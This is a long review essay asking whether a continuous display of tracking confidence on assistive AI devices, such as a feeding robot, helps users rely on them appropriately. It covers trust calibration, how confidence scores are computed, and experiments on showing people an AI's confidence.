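# Does Showing Users How Well an Assistive AI Is Tracking Them Improve Their Reliance on It?

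## What a tracking indicator shows and what good reliance means

Some assistive machines have to sense a person before they can help. A feeding robot follows a mouth with a camera, a headset for a blind child picks out classmates' faces, and a prosthetic hand reads signals from the wearer's muscles. How well the sensing works varies from moment to moment. A designer can indicate this to users with a light, sound, vibration, number or picture, hoping they will let the machine act only when it is sensing well. Studying whether people behave this way requires distinguishing some terms that are easily confused.

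Consider someone who cannot move their arms and eats with a robot's help. The robot lifts a piece of potato on a fork, a camera picks up the face, and software works out where the mouth is and steers the fork towards it. A lamp on the arm glows brightly while the camera has a clear view, and it dims as the view gets worse, because the person has turned to talk, say, or low sun has hit the lens. (The lamp is an invented example. Studies of real feeding robots come later, with those of other devices that act on the body.)

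The brightness of the lamp shows the robot's *tracking confidence*, which is a system's running estimate of how well it is sensing or following a person. The lamp is a *tracking indicator*, meaning any signal that shows tracking confidence to someone. The estimate comes from the system, so it can be wrong. For example, a face printed on a T-shirt might make the lamp bright while the robot moves the fork toward the wrong place.

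### Four things that resemble tracking confidence

How well an AI is tracking its user at a given moment is most easily confused with its accuracy over many uses. Suppose a feeding robot gets 95 of every 100 bites to the eater's mouth. The eater faces the camera for 90 of the 100 bites and turns away for the other 10, and all five misses happen while they are turned away. The robot then succeeds every time in one position and half the time in the other, so 95% describes neither. A tracking indicator is useful only if it distinguishes the two positions as they occur.

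A yes-or-no "person detected" state is coarser. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), a safety standard for non-medical personal care robots, defines a "safeguarded space" as one where the robot starts a safety function, such as slowing down, if it detects a person. A lamp showing only this kind of detection would look the same whether the software had barely found the face or had a perfect view of it.

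An explanation gives different information from a tracking indicator. In *Trust in automation*, still the standard review, Lee and See (2004) distinguish information about a machine's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Tracking confidence is performance information. "The arm stopped because a hand crossed in front of the mouth" is process information, and a person could understand it completely without learning how good the camera's view is now. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, a summary of an engineering standard on transparency, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why. A system could meet that need without showing how well it is tracking the user.

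Another kind of feature tells the user what the machine will do next, such as a voice announcing that the fork will arrive in two seconds. The robot can announce this and do it even with a poor view of the face. Designers often want several of these features at once. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) lists transparency cues, explanations of intent and adaptive feedback among the ways to help people form accurate expectations of a robot. But if an experimenter adds a confidence lamp, an explanation and an announcement together and people behave more sensibly, we can't tell whether the lamp helped.

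### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is something the person does. The eater relies on the robot by opening their mouth and keeping still as the fork comes in, and relies on it more heavily by also watching television. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance in practice comes in degrees, one of which is no longer checking on the machine, though they often write as if people simply switch automation on or off.

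Trust and reliance are loosely connected. In the psychological model that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because operators may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on systems to reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what the system can do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that some people rely on a machine they do not trust because they must. This is a marginal case in an office, but it may be ordinary for a person who cannot lift a fork and whose carer has gone home.

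A rise in trust is therefore not a success in itself. If a fault kept the lamp bright all through the meal, the eater might well come to trust the robot more, even though the fork landed only as often as before. They would then stop watching at the moments when watching could have spared them a jab in the cheek. An accurate lamp that dims often might lower trust and make the meal safer. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, states the usual view in the field that trust should match what the system can do, not be as high as possible.

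*Overreliance* means relying on a system when the person's alternative is better, and *underreliance* means not relying on it when the system is better. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse, and many engineers still use those words. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

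*Appropriate reliance* means relying on the system when it will do better than the person's alternative, and not otherwise. Much of the research uses a narrower definition. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, an AI gives advice on a decision, and people rely appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A feeding robot brings a fork rather than advice, and the sensible response depends on what else is available. If a carer is sitting alongside, a dim lamp is a good reason to ask for help. For someone eating alone, the alternative may be not eating, and a bite with middling odds could be worth attempting. One bad bite also does not prove overreliance. If the robot succeeds nine times in ten and the alternative is worse, accepting the bite was the right choice even when it failed, so reliance has to be judged over many bites.

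### What well-matched trust consists of

Trust can fail to match a machine's abilities in more than one way, and Lee and See distinguish calibration, resolution and specificity.

A person's trust in a machine is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If a feeding robot reaches the mouth cleanly on nine bites in ten, an eater who expects about nine has well-calibrated trust. Someone who expects ten overtrusts the robot, and someone who expects five distrusts it.

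Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a machine's ability. Suppose the robot's success rate falls from 95% to 50% when the eater slumps in the chair, but the eater's expectation of success slips only from "nearly always" to "usually". The eater's trust has poor resolution because it changed little when the robot's ability changed a lot.

Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. An eater with high *functional* specificity might trust the robot to find their mouth but not to notice that they are still chewing. *Temporal* specificity applies the same idea to time. The eater's trust might drop while the sun shines into the camera lens and recover once someone draws the curtain.

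A tracking indicator is most relevant to temporal specificity. Knowing the robot's average accuracy could in principle give a buyer well-calibrated trust in the robot as a whole, but the buyer still wouldn't know how it is performing on a particular bite. The indicator also poses a risk to functional specificity, because a user may take a bright lamp to mean that all is well. The lamp shows only how well the robot can see the face, and is no evidence that the potato is secure on the fork or cool enough to eat.

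### Who is relying

The word "user" is too broad here because it covers people in different roles. An *operator* controls the system. A *recipient* is the person it acts on. A *bystander* is someone the system senses but who neither controls it nor receives its service. In the feeding case, a carer who starts and stops the robot from a tablet is the operator, the person eating is the recipient, and a grandchild who leans into the camera's view is a bystander.

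The first two roles have a basis in engineering standards. ISO's 2014 standard defines the operator as the person whose job is to start, monitor and stop the robot and to change its settings and programs. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary for the field, keeps that definition nearly word for word. The 2014 standard defines a "user" as either the operator or the beneficiary of the robot's service, and one person can be both. Someone who is fed by a robot arm and can stop it with a head switch is both, and so is the wearer of a prosthetic hand. The IEEE transparency standard is a better precedent for bystanders. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of that standard that puts the general public and bystanders in a separate group from users.

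How people can use an indicator depends on their role. The carer can stop the arm. An eater without a switch can close their mouth, turn away or call out, but can do so in time only if the lamp faces them as well as the carer. The grandchild can hardly rely on the robot at all. In other settings, bystanders do adjust to being tracked. For example, a classmate who assumes that the blind child's headset has recognised them may wait for a greeting that never comes. For bystanders, then, reliance means acting as though the system has them correctly in view, which is a weaker form of reliance than letting a robot put a fork in one's mouth.

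### How researchers measure reliance

The most direct evidence of reliance is whether people switch the system on, follow it, refuse it or override it. In experiments with AI advice, researchers often report how frequently people agree with the AI and how frequently they switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis emphasise that neither figure shows whether that reliance was warranted. An eater who accepts every bite has an agreement rate of 100%, however good or bad the robot is. To study appropriate reliance, researchers have to record separately how often people go along with the system when it is wrong and how often they refuse it when it is right.

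A stricter method asks people to decide first, then shows them the AI's advice and lets them change their minds. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review work this way. The method yields two proportions. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the correct answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. The method leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it's impossible to tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on themselves.

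This design works well for advice but poorly for assistive devices, because the eater cannot first bring the fork to their own mouth and then compare. Also, when someone turns a bite down, nobody sees where the fork would have gone, so an experimenter who wants to count underreliance has to reconstruct the fork's path from recordings or a simulation.

Driving research usually measures reliance by takeovers, in which a person takes the wheel back from an automated car. The equivalent at the table is a carer stopping the arm. A useful takeover comes after the tracking has begun to fail and before anyone gets hurt. The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret, because the person may have judged that all was well or may not have been looking.

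Measuring how long people spend monitoring the robot helps with that ambiguity. Heron and Lau describe reliance in terms of how closely people watch a robot, when they intervene, and whether they defer to it or override it. Whether less watching is good depends on its timing. Ideally, people look away while the tracking is sound and look back when it degrades, so total monitoring time for a session is weak evidence of good reliance. An indicator can also draw attention to itself, so that an eater watches the lamp instead of the fork.

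Questionnaires are the weakest measure of reliance, and they are very common. Heron and Lau observe that studies of trust in robots have mostly used questionnaires filled in after a short, often scripted session, which reveal little about how trust changes along the way. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem. Rehman asked 342 AI users in South Korea to rate this, and warns that their ratings may be wrong because checking calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performed. Questionnaires are still useful in work with disabled people. Someone with no alternative will accept every bite whatever the lamp shows, so their behaviour will look like confidence, and a researcher can find out that they were frightened only by asking.

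### The question

The question is whether adding a continuous display of tracking confidence to an assistive system leads people to rely on the system more at moments when it will do better than their alternative, and less at moments when it will not. Good reliance requires both. A display that raises reliance regardless of how well the system will do reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, and whether people are better off then depends on how good the system was to begin with.

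No randomised experiment appears to have tested this question with people who depend on a device that tracks them, so the evidence here comes from related work. The review starts with the theory of when a confidence signal can help. It then covers experiments in which people judge an AI's answers while seeing its confidence, driving-simulator studies in which a display runs continuously, and experiments that compare constant displays with warnings and other signals. Studies of blind and deaf users, and of robots and devices that act on the body, are closer to assistive uses such as feeding. The last group of studies covers people whom a system tracks but who do not operate it.

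## When showing confidence can improve reliance, in theory

A tracking indicator can improve reliance only if its reading falls when the system is about to fail, and if the person then has a better option than relying on the system. Whether the reading falls depends on how the software computes tracking confidence. Camera-based systems usually compute it from a neural network's scores, from a filter that follows the person between frames, or from both.

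### Where the number comes from

A face detector is a neural network that outputs a box around each face in an image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Its designers train it on photographs in which people have marked the faces, adjusting it until marked faces score high and everything else scores low. The score therefore reflects how closely part of an image resembles the faces in those photographs. It can't be read as a probability of being right until someone has checked how often boxes with a given score do contain faces.

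Pose estimation models locate *keypoints* on the body, such as the nose, elbows and ankles. Many of them produce a heatmap for each keypoint, a grid of values that peak where the keypoint seems most likely to be. The software takes the cell with the highest value as the keypoint's position and uses that value as its confidence. Gu, Chen and Yao (2023), in *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, call such scores ad hoc. Other models calculate confidence by subtracting an estimated spread from 1, and at least one gives every keypoint a confidence of 1.

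Gu and colleagues calculated the heatmap's peak, which serves as the confidence score, after ideal training. Designers draw the training heatmaps as blobs of a fixed width, w. If s is the spread of the positions that human annotators would mark for a keypoint, the peak is w² / (w² + s²). But the standard accuracy score allows larger errors on people who take up more of the image. If t is the allowed error, the expected accuracy is t² / (t² + s²). Suppose w and s are both 2 pixels. The confidence score is then 0.5 for everyone, but the expected accuracy is 0.9 for someone near the camera, where t is 6 pixels, and 0.5 for someone further away, where t is 2.

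The peaks still carry information. When Gu and colleagues replaced one standard model's scores with a constant, its average precision fell from 72.4 to 67.5. Average precision is a benchmark measure that depends partly on ranking good pose estimates above bad ones. Perfect ranking would have given 75.6, so the original scores achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over a constant score.

Detector readings jump from frame to frame, so devices that track a person often smooth the readings with a *Kalman filter*. The filter combines a prediction with each new measurement and keeps a running estimate of its uncertainty, expressed as a variance, which is the square of the typical error. For example, a filter might track the left-right position of an eater's mouth, updating 30 times a second.

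1. *Start.* The filter's current estimate is that the mouth is at 100 mm, with a variance of 2.
2. *Predict.* The filter assumes that the mouth has stayed roughly where it was. It keeps the estimate of 100 mm but adds 2 to the variance, making 4, because the mouth may have moved a little.
3. *Measure.* The detector puts the mouth at 106 mm. The designer has set the variance of the detector's readings at 4.
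4. *Weigh.* The filter divides its own variance by the sum of the two variances: 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. This fraction is the *gain*. The filter moves its estimate that far towards the measurement, to 103 mm.
5. *Update.* The new measurement reduces the variance to (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2, and the cycle begins again.

A variance of 2 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 mm, and a designer could make a lamp dim as that error grows. If a hand covers the mouth, no measurement comes in and the variance grows by 2 with every frame. After one second the variance is 62 and the typical error is about 8 mm, so the lamp is dim, as a tracking indicator should be when the estimate is this uncertain.

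### How the number can mislead

The filter handles missing measurements well but is much worse at handling wrong ones. In the simple version above, the variance ends up at 2 whether the detector puts the mouth at 101 mm or at 140 mm, because the variance depends only on the designer's assumptions about how people move and how noisy the detector is. Designers can add a check that compares each measurement with the prediction. The typical gap should be √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 mm, so a gap of 40 mm suggests that something is wrong. Many trackers discard such measurements. But if the eater's head has jerked in a spasm, the measurement is correct, and a filter that discards it will keep steering the fork to where the mouth used to be.

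Lag causes a similar problem. If a turning head moves the mouth at 150 mm a second, the mouth travels 5 mm between frames. With a gain of 0.5, the filter's estimate settles 5 mm behind the mouth, but its reported typical error is still 1.4 mm. A filter that also estimates speed can remove most of this lag during steady movement, but not when the head suddenly starts, stops or turns back. Averaging confidence over a second to stop the lamp flickering also makes the lamp dim late.

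A system can also follow the wrong person with high confidence. When a grandchild leans into view, the detector gives the child's face a high score because the face is clearly visible, and the filter then follows it smoothly with a small variance. Neither the score nor the variance measures whether the face is the user's. Benchmark results do little to expose this error, because the usual benchmarks treat everyone in a photograph as a valid target and would count locating the grandchild accurately as a success.

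Even with the right person in view, networks can be overconfident. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) studied YOLO-Pose models, which designers often choose for real-time use. These models give each detected person a single confidence score, which does not show how precisely the model has located each keypoint. The team trained an extra component to estimate the likely error for each keypoint, but its estimates tended to be too small on new images because models make smaller errors on the images they learned from. The models also often confused left and right legs, and the error estimates for knees and ankles were especially unreliable. One recent model's built-in error estimates differed from the actual errors by about 39% on average, compared with 3% to 7% for the team's corrected estimates.

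Sensing can also be worse for people whose bodies or movements are rare in the training data, and these are often the people assistive systems are built for. *AJAHR* (2025), a paper on body models for people with amputations, cites a survey of 704 public datasets of human movement, none of which included disabled people playing sports or doing daily tasks. In *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026), Qi, Zhang and colleagues set out to improve an earlier dataset in which prosthetic elbows made up 0.19% of the labelled elbows. Models trained on able-bodied people often predict joints that aren't there, such as a wrist on a limb that ends above the wrist.

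More varied training data helps but does not remove the gap. Qi and colleagues raised the share of prosthetic elbows in their data to 5.81%, mostly with AI-generated images, and trained several models to label each joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. The smallest model correctly labelled 90% of biological joints but only 54% of prosthetic ones and 28% of absent ones. The best model reached 92% on prosthetic joints and 86% on absent ones, but a wearable device may be able to run only a small model.

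For wheelchair users, *SAFER-Activities* (2026) found that the knees, ankles and head were the hardest keypoints for every model tested, even in a laboratory with little variety in lighting or viewpoint. A feeding robot has to find the head. All these results concern accuracy. An indicator could still be useful to someone whom the system tracks badly, provided that confidence fell along with accuracy. Whether it does needs separate testing. The video benchmark *InclusiveVidPose* begins to address this with a metric for how consistent a model's estimates are between residual and intact limbs.

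A device's reliability also depends on how a person uses it. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that describe photographs, using pictures blind people had taken of household products. The best model described 98% of the clear pictures correctly, but 75% of those that were blurred, badly framed or rotated, and 69% of those with several such flaws. The study tested captioning rather than tracking, but it shows how much reliability can vary for the same user. Garg and colleagues also note that most such tools give users no confidence rates.

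### Calibration and discrimination

Engineers usually judge confidence by its calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches the success rate. The standard summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, sort the attempts into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group, find the gap between its average confidence and its actual success rate. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

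ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |success rate in group g − average confidence in group g|

Here n_g is the number of attempts in group g and N is the total number of attempts. A perfectly calibrated signal has an ECE of 0.

A perfectly calibrated signal can also be useless. The robot from earlier never misses while the eater faces the camera (90 bites in 100) but misses half the time while the eater is turned away. A display that always shows 95%, the overall success rate, has an ECE of 0 but can't help the eater tell which bites will fail. A second display shows 60% when the eater faces the camera and 40% when the eater is turned away. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, but it separates the two positions perfectly.

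The second display has discrimination, which is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher reading than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first display scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second scores about 0.97. With experience, an eater could learn that 40% on the second display means a bite is likely to fail, but experience would not help with the first display. A newcomer who took the second display's 60% literally would refuse many good bites. The experiments in the next section bear on how well people learn to correct a biased signal.

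The distinction also applies when a system estimates position and gives a range instead of a success probability. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates body position from radar, uses a form of ECE that checks whether, for example, 90% of true positions fall within the range that should contain 90% of them. It also reports how wide the ranges are, because well-calibrated ranges can be too wide to be useful. For example, knowing that their mouth is almost certainly within 20 cm of the fork's target doesn't help a user decide whether to open their mouth.

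Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination. When Klushyn and colleagues recalibrated one small model, the average gap between its predicted and actual errors fell from 11% to 4%, but their score for how well the error estimates ranked good keypoints above bad ones stayed at 0.935 (a random order scores 0.791). The score stayed the same because this kind of recalibration rescales the estimates but barely changes their order.

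A confidence display also has to separate good outputs from bad ones in the cases where people need help telling them apart. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which expert players saw suggestions from AI teammates with confidence scores. When the humans and the AIs disagreed, using the AIs' confidence to choose an answer was close to guessing. On one question, an AI gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while another gave the right answer with 87%. Similarly, a tracking indicator might distinguish a clear face from an empty chair, which the eater can do unaided, but not a good view from a slightly misplaced one.

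### What an indicator is worth

Even a signal that discriminates well may not be worth displaying. An invented example shows what the signal's value depends on. Suppose a successful bite from the robot is worth 1 to the eater and a failed one is worth −4, because it hurts. Asking a carer instead always works, but it is slower and leaves the eater less independent, so it is worth 0.5. If the robot succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average. This is better than asking a carer only when p is above 90%.

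Tracking is good 90% of the time, and the robot then succeeds on 98% of bites, so relying on it is worth 0.9 per bite. Tracking is poor the other 10% of the time, and the robot then succeeds on 60% of bites, so relying on it is worth −1. The eater should use the robot when tracking is good and the carer when it is poor. Without an indicator, the eater does best by always relying on the robot, which yields 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71 per bite. The table compares this with several indicators, assuming that the eater turns to the carer at every warning.

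| What the eater has to go on | Average value per bite |
|---|---|
| No indicator, never relies | 0.50 |
| No indicator, always relies | 0.71 |
| Perfect indicator | 0.86 |
| Indicator that catches 80% of poor spells, with false warnings in 10% of good spells | 0.79 |
| The same, but with false warnings in 30% of good spells | 0.72 |
| The same as the previous row, less a cost of 0.02 for monitoring the indicator | 0.70 |

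The last indicator catches four poor spells in five, and the eater would still be better off without it. To see why, let h be the share of poor spells that the indicator catches, f the share of good spells in which it gives a false warning, and c the cost of monitoring it. Catching a poor spell replaces −1 with 0.5, a gain of 1.5, and poor spells make up 10% of bites. A false warning replaces 0.9 with 0.5, a loss of 0.4, and good spells make up 90% of bites. Compared with always relying, the gain is therefore:

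gain = 0.15h − 0.36f − c

False warnings matter a lot because good tracking is so common. With h at 80% and no monitoring cost, the indicator stops being worthwhile when it gives false warnings in a third of good spells. With a monitoring cost of 0.02, that limit falls to about 28%.

The first condition for benefit is therefore a *valid signal*. The indicator must distinguish good spells from bad ones well enough that the robot's chance of success after a warning is clearly below the break-even point. If the indicator gives false warnings in 30% of good spells, the robot still succeeds on 89% of the bites that come with a warning. The break-even point is 90%, so heeding the warning gains almost nothing.

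The second condition is a *usable alternative*. Suppose the carer has gone home and the fallback is to skip the bite, which is worth 0. The break-even point drops to 80%. The indicator with false warnings in only 10% of good spells was worth 0.08 per bite when the carer was there. Its value is now very slightly negative, even if monitoring it takes no effort. If skipping the bite were worth −1, relying would be at least as good as skipping even in poor spells, and a perfect indicator would have no value for this decision, though it might still help the eater brace for a bad bite.

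The person also needs *time to act*, because even an accurate warning may be useless if it comes as the fork touches the lips. Suppose lag makes half of the correct warnings come too late to refuse the bite, while false warnings do as much harm as before. The gain from the better indicator falls from 0.084 to 0.024, and subtracting 0.02 for the burden of monitoring leaves only 0.004.

Finally, the person needs *attention to spare*. A monitoring penalty of 0.02 means that watching the lamp is as bad as losing one successful bite in 50. Even a perfect indicator gains only 0.15 per bite, so no indicator is worth having if the penalty is larger than that. A person who looks at the lamp only half the time gets at most about half its benefit. Driving-simulator studies, discussed later, have measured the burden of watching a display in practice.

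A fair test of an indicator should compare it with telling users the robot's average accuracy. In the example, an eater who distrusts the robot and never uses it gets 0.5 per bite, and the better indicator would raise that to 0.79. But an eater told only that the robot succeeds 94% of the time would be justified in always relying on it, which gives 0.71. If an experiment instead compares the indicator with giving users no information, most of the measured gain could come from learning the robot's average accuracy.

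A change in the reading matters to this decision only if it crosses the break-even point. If a continuous display drops from 99% to 95% and both readings are above that point, the eater has no reason to do anything differently. The extra detail of a continuous display is useful when the break-even point moves, for example when the carer leaves or the food is hot.

### Matching the system's confidence to the person's own

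Real eaters have evidence besides the lamp, which the example so far has left out. For example, an eater can see that a potato is about to fall off the fork while the camera is tracking only the face. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in such cases even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. A sensible person here is one who never becomes less willing to act when either the AI's confidence or their own confidence in success rises.

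An invented set of 200 bites shows how this can happen.

| Situation | Lamp's reading | Eater's own view | Successful bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun shines in the lens, so the robot slows down | 75% | Doubtful | 19 of 20 |
| The eater has slumped without noticing | 75% | Confident | 11 of 20 |
| The food sits badly on the fork | 90% | Doubtful | 64 of 80 |
| Nothing is wrong | 90% | Confident | 80 of 80 |

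The lamp is perfectly calibrated because 30 of the 40 bites marked 75% succeed, as do 144 of the 160 marked 90%. The eater's own view is also informative, since 91% of bites succeed when the eater is confident and 83% when the eater is doubtful. With the same values as before, the eater should accept the robot's bite in the first and last situations and ask the carer in the other two.

But this would mean accepting a bite when the lamp is dim and the eater is doubtful, and refusing one when the lamp is brighter and the eater is just as doubtful. A sensible person would not do that. The best rule a sensible person would follow is to accept only when the lamp is bright and the eater is confident, which yields 0.70 per bite instead of the possible 0.725.

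Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* if success never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both go up. The lamp's confidence is not human-aligned, because between the first two situations its reading stays the same and the eater's confidence rises, but the success rate falls from 95% to 55%. They show that *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's own confidence, is enough to fix this. When the eater is doubtful, the lamp would then read 95% in the sun and 80% for the badly placed food. When the eater is confident, it would read 55% after the slump and 100% when nothing is wrong. Accepting every bite marked above 90% would then be both sensible and optimal.

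To check the theory, they reanalysed about 15,000 answers from 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes with AI advice. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only at identifying cities, which was also the task where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own. The researchers urge caution about this result because the tasks also differed in other ways.

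Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Participants whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

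But those groups had seen different selections of cards, so they differed in more than the AI's alignment. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the experimenters had realigned the AI's confidence using multicalibration. This group made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence for that gain was weak in cases where the first guess had been poor. The authors suspect that a more thorough realignment would help more.

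Alignment might also make an AI's confidence easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a person loses, with and without alignment, while learning the best rule over T decisions. Suppose the person has H levels of confidence and the AI has B. Without alignment, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), since each combination of levels may need its own rule. With perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and a simple method keeps the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T). This bound does not depend on B, so displaying the AI's confidence in finer levels does not increase it.

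Applying this to tracking raises several problems. Multicalibration requires knowing the person's confidence before setting the display, and an eater can hardly rate each bite in advance. That confidence may also change. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), seeing an AI's confidence pulls people's own confidence towards it, so a system might need to rematch its readings after people have used it. The learning result assumes that people always find out what would have happened, which is not true of a refused bite. The theory also covers separate yes-or-no decisions, while tracking confidence changes continuously as the fork approaches. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe multicalibration for sequences of decisions as an open area of research.

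Despite these problems, the basic argument applies to a tracking indicator. Even if the indicator is calibrated on average, its reading may not add the right information to what the person can already see.

### Showing confidence that is deliberately wrong

If people misread confidence in a predictable way, a designer could distort the displayed confidence to compensate. Suppose an eater asks for the carer only when the lamp reads below 80%, although the break-even point is 90%. When the system's actual confidence is 85%, the eater would wrongly go ahead if the lamp showed 85%, but would correctly ask for the carer if it showed 75%.

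*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea with the same four kinds of question, about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. People answered, saw advice that they believed came from an AI, and could then revise their answers. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. In the first round of data, people changed their responses only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes and used it to find the distortion of the advice that should produce the most accurate final answers. That distortion overstated how confident the advice should be.

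They then randomly assigned new participants, 50 for each kind of question, to see either the original or the inflated confidence. Inflated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all of the tasks. In a repeat with people in the UK, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Inflating the confidence never changed which answer the advice favoured or the order of the confidence levels, so discrimination was the same in both groups and the improvement came entirely from how people responded to the numbers.

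The result depends on the quality of the advice, which was right 78% to 90% of the time. People answering alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so nudging them towards the advice was bound to help on average. This reduced underreliance but did not help people spot bad advice. In the feeding example, making the lamp overstate confidence would at best persuade a reluctant eater to rely always, for 0.71 per bite, and would hide the periods of poor performance that the indicator is meant to reveal. When failures are serious, understating confidence may be more useful. The researchers' calculations show that either overstating or understating confidence can be best, depending on how people misjudge the advice and themselves.

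Participants also could not find out that the numbers were inflated, because they were never told which answers were right. Someone who eats with a robot every day would find out quickly, and might then discount the display or stop believing it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use, and that they did not study how people adapt over time.

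A distorted reading also suits only one break-even point. With the values above, an eater should rely on the system when its chance of success is above 90% if a carer is present, and above 80% if the alternative is to skip the bite. An accurate reading of 85% supports the right choice in both cases. If a designer lowered it to 75% to make the eater more careful with a carer present, the eater would refuse food worth accepting when alone.

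## Experiments in which people judge an AI's answers with its confidence in view

In a typical experiment on displayed confidence, people answer a question, see an AI's answer, and can then switch to it. For example, a person might read a stranger's age, job and education, guess the stranger's income, and then see the AI's guess with a figure such as "90% confident". After a few dozen cases, the researchers compare people who saw the figure with people who saw only the AI's answer. If the figure works as designers hope, the people who saw it switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong, and get more answers right overall.

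People were assigned to the two displays at random, which isolates the effect of the confidence figure. But the AI in these experiments answers questions about strangers, puzzles or patterns of dots and does not sense the person using it, so the results apply only partly to indicators of how well an AI is tracking its user.

### Following confidence without getting more answers right

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people guess whether adults from a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more. Half of the participants saw how often the AI was right about similar adults, for example 9 times out of 10. The AI was well calibrated, and each person's cases were split equally among five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%.

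Participants who saw the AI's confidence figure switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but below that level the figure made little difference. Those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level, so they had not worked out which cases the AI was likely to get wrong. Another nine people saw a chart of how each fact had contributed to the AI's answer, and they also switched about equally often at every level.

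Yet showing the AI's confidence did not make people's final answers detectably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Even when the AI's confidence was low, it was more accurate than they were, so relying on their own judgment instead offered no gain in accuracy.

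The benefit can be small even if people switch to the AI's answer more often. On a yes-or-no question, switching matters only when the person and the AI disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. If people switch equally readily whether the AI is right or wrong, the gain in correct answers is the rise in the switching rate multiplied by the number of disagreements in which the AI is right minus the number in which the person is right.

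- *High confidence.* In 100 cases, the person and the AI disagree 20 times, and the AI is right in 16 of them. Raising the switching rate from 50% to 75% gains 0.25 × (16 − 4) = 3 correct answers.
- *Low confidence.* In another 100 cases they disagree 45 times, and the AI is right in 24 of them. Cutting the switching rate from 50% to 40% loses 0.1 × (24 − 21) = 0.3 correct answers.

Seeing the AI's confidence changed people's behaviour considerably but added only 2.7 correct answers in 200, or about 1.4 percentage points. The experiment compared 36 people who saw the confidence with 36 who did not. That is too few to detect such a small gain reliably, so the result is better evidence of a small gain than of no gain.

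Showing confidence may help more with an assistive device, because the person's alternative can still work when the device fails. When low sun blinds a feeding device's camera, a carer can still find the eater's mouth. If a dim lamp signals poor tracking, the user can then turn to a clearly better option, which participants in the income task could not do. In a dark room, though, the camera and the carer may both have trouble.

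Later experiments have had mixed results on whether showing confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants worked first with plain AI advice and then with an added feature. Those who were shown the AI's confidence followed correct advice more and incorrect advice less than before. Practice might explain part of the change, since the confidence always came second. But participants who got detailed explanations instead hardly changed their reliance, so practice is unlikely to explain all of it.

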